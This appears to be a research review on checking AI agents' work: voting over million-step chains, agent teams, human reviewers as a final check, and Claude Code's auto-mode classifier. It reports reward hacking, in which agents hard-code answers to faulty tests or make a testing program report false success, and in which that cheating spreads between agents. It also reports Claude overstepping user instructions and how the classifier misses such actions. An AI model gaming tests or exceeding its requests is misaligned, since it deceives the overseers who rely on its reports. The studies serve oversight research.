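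A similar approach for the shop's refund feature would be to run the code on a test account, click the button twice and give the reviewer the payment records along with the code. A reviewer that missed the bug in the code might still notice that the customer received the money twice.

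## Experiments on long chains and teams of agents

A reviewer that misses some errors may still be good enough for a single pull request, but in a job with thousands of steps, each built on the last, one missed error can ruin everything after it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the whole job fails: the number of steps multiplied by the share of accepted steps that are wrong. For this limit to guarantee that a 1,000-step job fails at most 1% of the time, no more than one accepted step in 100,000 can be wrong.

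### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a far better result on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper used 20 disks, which take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone began to fail beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

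Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a new agent. Each agent received the strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

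$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

Each vote added to the lead multiplies the odds of a correct choice by p/(1 − p), much as each independent gate multiplies the odds in Aksu's formula. Single answers in this experiment were wrong on the order of once in a thousand moves. At that error rate, the formula gives the following results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no errors in the whole puzzle |
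|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Even if one in ten individual answers were wrong, a lead of eight votes would give the system a more than 95% chance of finishing.

Small steps are essential because votes count only when answers match exactly. If agents got 99% of moves right and each had to produce 1,000 moves at once, hardly any two attempts would agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the job would cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per agent.

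The arithmetic also assumes that errors in repeated answers to the same move are independent. In two separate runs on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both runs. This is consistent with independent errors, but a sample of 10,000 can easily miss a rare difficult move. In the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves, but there were many more when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers and asking again reduced the number, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

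A single hard move can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose that, for one of the million moves, each answer had only a 60% chance of being right. A vote that required a lead of three would get that move right 77% of the time, so the whole job would fail almost a quarter of the time, even though the average accuracy had barely changed.

The method also needs answers that a program can compare. A program can check whether two agents moved the same disk to the same peg, but two correct versions of the shop's refund feature would rarely match line by line. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide whether two answers are equivalent, but that model could make mistakes too. The agents' instructions also included the solution strategy, so the experiment shows that they can carry out a plan reliably, not that they can find one. In early tests on multiplying large numbers,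 Meyerson and colleagues also had agents vote on how to divide up the problem, and described the results as promising.

### Steps that defeat the vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same voting rule on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap sides along a single row. With 13 checkers of each colour, the solution takes only 195 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini never completed it, even with voting. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it lost count of a long run of identical checkers when writing down the new position.

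Extra votes make an error more likely on a move where a wrong answer is more probable than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé had the model look further ahead when its first answers for a move disagreed. It then predicted eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and the vote combined these predictions. A miscount may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Looking ahead in this way raised o4-mini's success rate on the 195-move puzzle from 0% to 76% and used four to five times as much text as ordinary voting.

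Because the method looks ahead only after a disagreement, it can't correct a unanimous mistake. On GPT-5.2's longest puzzle, the usual 17 first answers were unanimously wrong so often that almost no attempt would have succeeded. Pushkin and Abbé collected 70 answers instead, which made a disagreement more likely, and the success rate reached 80%.

The hard moves differed considerably between models, so a panel of different models might get more of them right, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test one. Their result is more encouraging for mixed panels than Kohli's, but it comes from a single puzzle.

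### Teams on less orderly work

Most jobs don't come with a strategy and a list of identical steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided up the work, checked the results and combined them. In a decentralised team, the agents debated each other, and a hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The table gives the single agents' average success rate and the relative change for independent and centralised teams.

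| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news and a third examines the company's operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each action depends on the previous one. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. This division of work used computing time without helping.

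Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. There were exceptions, such as decentralised teams doing slightly better than single agents on office tasks. The study's most robust result was that teams help less when the single agent is already good. The exact threshold is less certain, partly because two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each.

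Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, not the number of wrong results. Across all the tasks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, the amplification figure did not significantly predict performance.

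Central checking caught some kinds of error. Agents contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1% in centralised teams and 16.8% in independent ones, and they left out information they had already established at rates of 8.3% and 24.1% respectively. But the coordinator and its messages used computing time, and Kim, Gu and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same total budget, so each team member had less to work with. The results therefore help an organisation decide how to divide a fixed budget, but they don't show that an extra reviewer with its own budget would make the work worse.

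Team performance also reached a limit with Gemini 2.0 Flash, peaking at seven agents and then falling. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, but this result concerns computing use, not accuracy.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their designs and predictions in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

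Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing special code for test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In the shop's case, a test might expect a refund of $12 when the correct amount is $10. A cheating agent would write code that returns 12 for that one order.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

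That comparison comes from teams whose members produced the cheats themselves, so the agents who saw one may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out by planting cheats in the files. With a single accepted cheat in the file, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without one. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Luna's high starting rate probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 did with an empty file and no such sentence.

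Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, as most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic check had marked as rejected. When Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw these cheats and the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway.

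The reviewer in that experiment was also GPT-5.6 Luna, so the model could recognise the cheat almost every time and still committed it as a worker. This differs from a blind spot, which exists before the agents have any contact and which a differently trained verifier may remove. Here the error spreads because one agent sees another's work, so the remedy is to control what agents see. Testing agents individually would also miss the problem, since very few cheated when they worked alone.

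A gate as good as Vaid's reviewer would still keep most of the copied cheats out of the finished product, but it would have many more to stop. If 4% of 1,000 workers cheat and the gate accepts one cheat in 172, fewer than one cheat gets through on average. If 34% cheat, about two do. With a weaker gate, the same rise in cheating would let many more through.

Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. But warnings worked poorly after the system had approved a cheat.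 In smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning if the file showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it carried no label.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking in a related experiment. They trained small models until the models learned to trick a testing program, then gave other agents examples of the resulting code. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 85% of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. A model's resistance to one kind of cheating is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to another.

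Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents. On hard problems, the cheating sometimes continued after the original cheater had left, and in some chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro it became more common and the comments defending it became more persuasive. When the chain worked on the full range of problems, honest solutions generally replaced the cheats. Separate verifiers that reviewed the code reduced the number of cheats in the final output but also rejected some genuine solutions.

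Both experiments made cheating unusually likely. Vaid's problems had no honest solution that could pass, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. Hu and colleagues trained their first cheaters in an environment that rewarded tricks. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but they don't show how often it starts in the teams of agents that companies use.

### What a reliable chain needs

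In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, each agent saw the accepted position but never another agent's vote, so one agent's wrong answer couldn't influence the others voting on the same move. Agents in the independent teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested also worked separately, but this wasn't enough because nothing compared their results afterwards. A safer design has agents work separately and then compares their answers before any of them enters the shared record.

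The comparison also needs to happen early. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 false statements into the first stage of a financial analysis by four agents. Later agents turned the false figures into calculations, then into prose and finally into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. Checks at every handoff left 16.2% of the errors in place. A single check at the end left 58.4%, which was 2.3 percentage points better than no check. Some of the advantage of checking at every handoff may come from checking more often, as well as sooner. The final check in this experiment was also automated, but a person who reads only the finished report would face the same disguised errors.

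Catching an error helps only if the system can recover from it. When the agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* reported a problem after checking their own work, they were right about 93% of the time, but they repaired between 24% and 76% of these errors, depending on the model. Meyerson and colleagues' system discarded a suspect answer and asked a new agent instead of having an agent repair it, which takes little work when the step is small.

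The acceptance test must also be hard to manipulate. Hu and colleagues' agents could pass the ordinary tests by making the testing program stop early and report success. A stricter version ran the solution separately and compared its outputs directly, which blocked the three tricks the researchers knew about. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Starting a fresh agent can also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Analysts that read other agents' work at length may need similar protection, because they can adopt those agents' views, as happened in the investigation described later.

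The shop could use such a chain to convert a million old refund records to a new format, because each record is a small job with a definite answer. Several agents can convert the same record separately, and a program can compare their results. Designing the refund feature suits this method less well, because the agents would first have to agree on what the feature should do, and two good designs might look nothing alike.

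## Experiments on how well people perform as the last check

A person who approves agents' work has a false-accept rate and a false-reject rate, just as an AI verifier does. Researchers can measure these rates in the same way, by planting known errors and counting how many the person catches.

### Approving one command at a time

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running commands. The company wanted an automated classifier to allow or block each command instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved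 it. The command never ran. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product and published these numbers in the post announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study, and blocking every command would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in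 ordinary traffic, so the classifier probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately.

That earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic had collected some of these from sessions in which an employee refused the action, so attentive people may catch some of what the classifier misses. The company wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, the classifier was "arguably a regression". It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

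In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, but it doesn't mean that they catch 39% of bad plans, because they may also reject a sound plan when they want something else.

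Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do different work from other users.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate among people who don't work in software. In a simulated day, an agent proposed 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of them, such as reading private messages or adding $12 of travel insurance, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. Yan described each action in plain language, and overreach was far more common than dangerous commands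 were in Anthropic's study. A user might also welcome some of the unrequested actions. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Approving a command is a narrower job than reviewing finished work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. An engineer who reviews the shop's refund feature can read the whole change and try it out, so we can't infer from the testers' low score how often that engineer would notice the double refund.

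People also miss errors in finished work. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. False alarms by the automated reviewer could explain some of that gap.

### When errors are rare

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory experiment in which participants searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

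Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether trained radiologists have the same problem at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload. About 0.3% of the hospital's cases usually show cancer, and the additions raised that to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

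The radiologists had missed 15 cancers during normal work. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The cancers were therefore visible to experts who expected to find some. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. But the number of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists also knew that the later session was a study.

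AI layers make errors rarer, so they may make the final human check harder to do well. Suppose the shop puts two gates in front of its engineer, with the error rates used earlier, and they miss bugs for unrelated reasons. The share of faulty changes that reach the engineer falls from 20% to about 1%. The remaining bugs are the ones hardest for the gates to detect, and the engineer has little reason to expect any. The radiologists' miss rates don't carry over directly, because reading code is different from searching an image. Still, Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, did far worse than Yan's participants, who saw seven unrequested actions among 18.

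### Deferring to the machine's verdict

A reviewer who sees an AI's verdict may accept it uncritically, a tendency known as automation bias. The broadest evidence on how people use AI advice is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

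Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. One team ran the same experiment with different material. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

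In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in a final human check. The findings suggest that a weaker human reviewer may lower the average accuracy of a stronger AI system. However, a final check exists mainly to stop serious errors, and an organisation might accept some wrongly rejected work in return. Average accuracy doesn't reflect that trade-off. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, so they didn't test current models.

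*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the errors. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three raters voted on each question, either without help or with one of two kinds of AI help. The table compares their accuracy on all questions with their accuracy on those the AI model got wrong when it answered alone.

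| Help for the raters | All questions | Questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Sonnet suggests up to three answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini splits up the question and suggests answers to the parts | 64.5% | 21.8% |

The raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but overall accuracy changed little because they did better on questions that the model got right. On unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the changes.

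The same study also gives a reason to keep people involved. Human errors correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. Someone who always knew whether to trust the unaided raters or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar advantage. On over 2,100 case descriptions, groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either people or models alone, because the two made different errors. A final human check can offer this benefit only if the reviewer's judgement differs from the AI's, which seems less likely once the reviewer has seen the AI's answer.

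### Checks by two people

Hospitals around the world have two nurses check certain drugs before a patient receives them, but there is little evidence that this works well. PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* describes a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, which found only one high-quality study in which double-checking reduced errors and none in which it reduced harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

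Part of the problem may be that the second nurse often isn't independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Double checks were usually "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. These checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. A reviewer who reads an AI verifier's approval before opening the pull request is in much the same position as the second nurse.

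Double-checking did better in a randomised trial with a simulated patient, in which two nurses identified more errors than one (PSNet, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, 2018). *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists reasons why nurses on real wards don't follow the procedure: frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A second checker can also make responsibility less clear, because each nurse may rely on the other.

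### Helping the reviewer

The contrast between commands and plans in Anthropic's data suggests asking people for fewer, larger decisions. A plan for the refund feature shows what the agent intends to do, while a single command may reveal little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that people who approve actions one at a time can also miss a series of permitted steps that adds up to something forbidden. For example, exporting customer records and uploading a file might each be routine, but together they could leak the records. The paper proposes an approval screen that restates what the user wanted, shows the combined consequence of the steps and lets the user check each claim.

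Moving decisions earlier doesn't always help, though. Yan had another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than the people who decided on every action without rules.

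Reviewers also seem to do better with evidence than with a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checking facts in AI-written text relied too much on an AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. For the refund feature, the payment records from a double click might therefore help the engineer more than another model's approval.

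Many approval systems give users little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some just ask whether to allow the action, which leaves the user "essentially guessing".

Planted test errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

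In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared planted targets with double reading, which a large Australian breast-screening service uses. Volunteers searched noisy images for a faint target that appeared in 4% of them. In one condition, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. With the planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling targets from harmless images. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

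More false alarms may still be acceptable before an irreversible action, such as deleting a database. Planted errors can also measure how good a reviewer is, as Evans and colleagues suggest for screening. If the shop plants 20 bugs over a few months and its engineer finds four, the shop knows it can't rely on that check.

### Escalation with a guarantee

Escalation avoids wasting people's attention on routine cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to guarantee how often the AI's decisions match human judgement on cases that aren't escalated. In their experiments, an AI judge predicts which of two answers people would prefer and gives a confidence score. The system accepts the prediction only if the score reaches a threshold, λ.

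To choose the threshold, the researchers use a few hundred cases that people have already labelled. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the accepted predictions disagree with people, and they stop lowering the threshold when that limit would exceed the tolerated rate, α. If new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones, then

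$$P(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The procedure can still produce a bad threshold if the labelled sample happens to be unrepresentative, but the chance of that is at most δ, which the user also chooses.

Jung and colleagues calculate a model's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with examples from a different human annotator, and averaging the results. A cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. If even the strongest model isn't confident enough, the system leaves the case undecided, and an organisation can give it to a person.

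In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people and used 500 labelled cases. The system decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repeated runs, in line with its δ of 10%. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to decide every case. On a set of chatbot answers, people agreed less with each other on the cases the system left undecided.

The guarantee limits only the average error rate across accepted cases. If the system decided 557 of 1,000 cases at a 90% target, about 56 of those decisions could be wrong, and all 56 could be the same kind of mistake. Stricter targets also need many more labels. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled cases that pass the threshold, with δ at 10% it takes 22 such cases to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, about 230 for 1% and about 2,300 for 0.1%. The standard for correctness is what most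 people prefer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

Many systems use a simpler rule and involve a person only when verifiers disagree, so no person sees unanimous errors like those of Kohli's panel. Human screening has the same weakness. The Australian service calls in a third radiologist only if the first two disagree, but Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

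Jung and colleagues' confidence score also depends on agreement, here among the same model's answers to several prompts. If the model has a misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time with high confidence. The human labels would show how often this happens, and the procedure would then set a stricter threshold. But the model's most confident errors would still be the last to reach a person.

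An organisation can find some of these errors by also having a person review a random sample of accepted work. Suppose 10,000 accepted changes contain 50 errors that every verifier missed. Someone who reads a random 5% of the changes will see only two or three of the errors. Over time, random review can show how common such errors are, but it won't stop most of them. Reviewing the work where an error would do the most harm can help more, if the organisation knows which work that is. The shop could, for example, have a person review every change that moves money.

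Escalation still depends on how well the person judges the escalated actions. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The 44 participants in this group decided only on those ten, but they blocked just 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for participants who had to decide on every action.

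Choosing between a person's answer and a model's is also difficult. Jain and colleagues found that choosing according to the AI's confidence worked better for fact-checking than relying on either alone. But Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than relying on the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

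### What people catch after AI has checked

No study seems to have directly measured how many errors people catch in work that AI layers have already accepted. To measure this, researchers would have to send work with known errors through the layers, give people whatever the layers accept, and count the errors those people catch.

According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 6 of those, or about 5%. They blocked 137 of the 937 that the classifier caught, or about 15%, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people. As a rough estimate, adding the testers as a final check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the post doesn't say how many different commands the study used, so a few difficult ones could account for the difference between the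 testers' two rates.

The raters in Shi and colleagues' study did better, correctly answering about 37% of the questions that a model got wrong, or 21% when they had the model's help. But the model had answered these questions only once, so its errors weren't ones that earlier checks had missed. The raters were online workers, and specialists might have corrected more.

These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, where an endless chain of AI gates released 500 correct pieces of work and 50 wrong ones. A person who caught 5% of the 50 errors would raise the share of correct work from 90.9% to 91.3%, and one who caught 37% would raise it to 94.1%. Both figures assume the person rejects no correct work.

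Human review did better in a study of working software projects. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Both people and AI had reviewed 139 changes that included an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these (78%), a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed. For instance, one person noticed that the file described a folder that didn't exist.

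Yang and colleagues then gave three AI coding agents the same changes and the full projects. Individually, the agents raised 1.3% to 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. Where the outcome was known, code authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, which suggests that most of those concerns mattered.

The study can't count flaws that both the people and the AI missed, so the 78% isn't a catch rate. The test of the three agents also used only concerns that people had raised, so anything else the agents found didn't count. People often didn't look closely. More than 70% of the 2,870 changes in the full sample received no substantive review from anyone.

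Instruction files may also be unusually hard for AI to review. Tests can't show whether a rule is necessary or out of date, and judging that often requires knowing the project. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on ordinary code in which single AI tools found 20% to 32% of the problems and four tools together found 41.5%.

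## Software: where AI review has taken over from human review

In software, organisations are withdrawing people from two jobs: approving an agent's actions while it works, and reading the code it has written. An agent now takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to figures that Osmani cites. However, many companies that let agents act without approval still have an engineer read the finished pull request.

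### How auto mode replaces approval of each action

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used replacement for human approval of each action. Its classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did. The classifier is a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design), so one model family checks its own work.

Anthropic tries to make the check more independent by limiting the classifier's input to the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so the agent can't win approval with a persuasive justification, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But leaving it out makes some actions harder to judge.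 If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval, because reading changes nothing and people can inspect the edits later through version control. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running shell commands. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. If the agent then tries to delete branches from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

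The check has up to two stages. First, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material and reasons at length before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of those in which Claude had overstepped. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the rates mentioned earlier. The second stage can only withdraw a block, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch a danger that the first stage missed.

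In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. An attentive user is better placed to judge authorisation, because they know what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it from a few messages.

After the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is available. The classifier's own blocks trigger this escalation, so a dangerous action that it misclassifies as harmless doesn't count towards either limit.

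On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and developers using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In an update on October 22, Anthropic was extending the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans and still promising to email enterprise administrators before changing theirs.

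Auto mode didn't always replace a person. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and for those users the classifier adds a check. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, where dangerous actions are usually less malicious.

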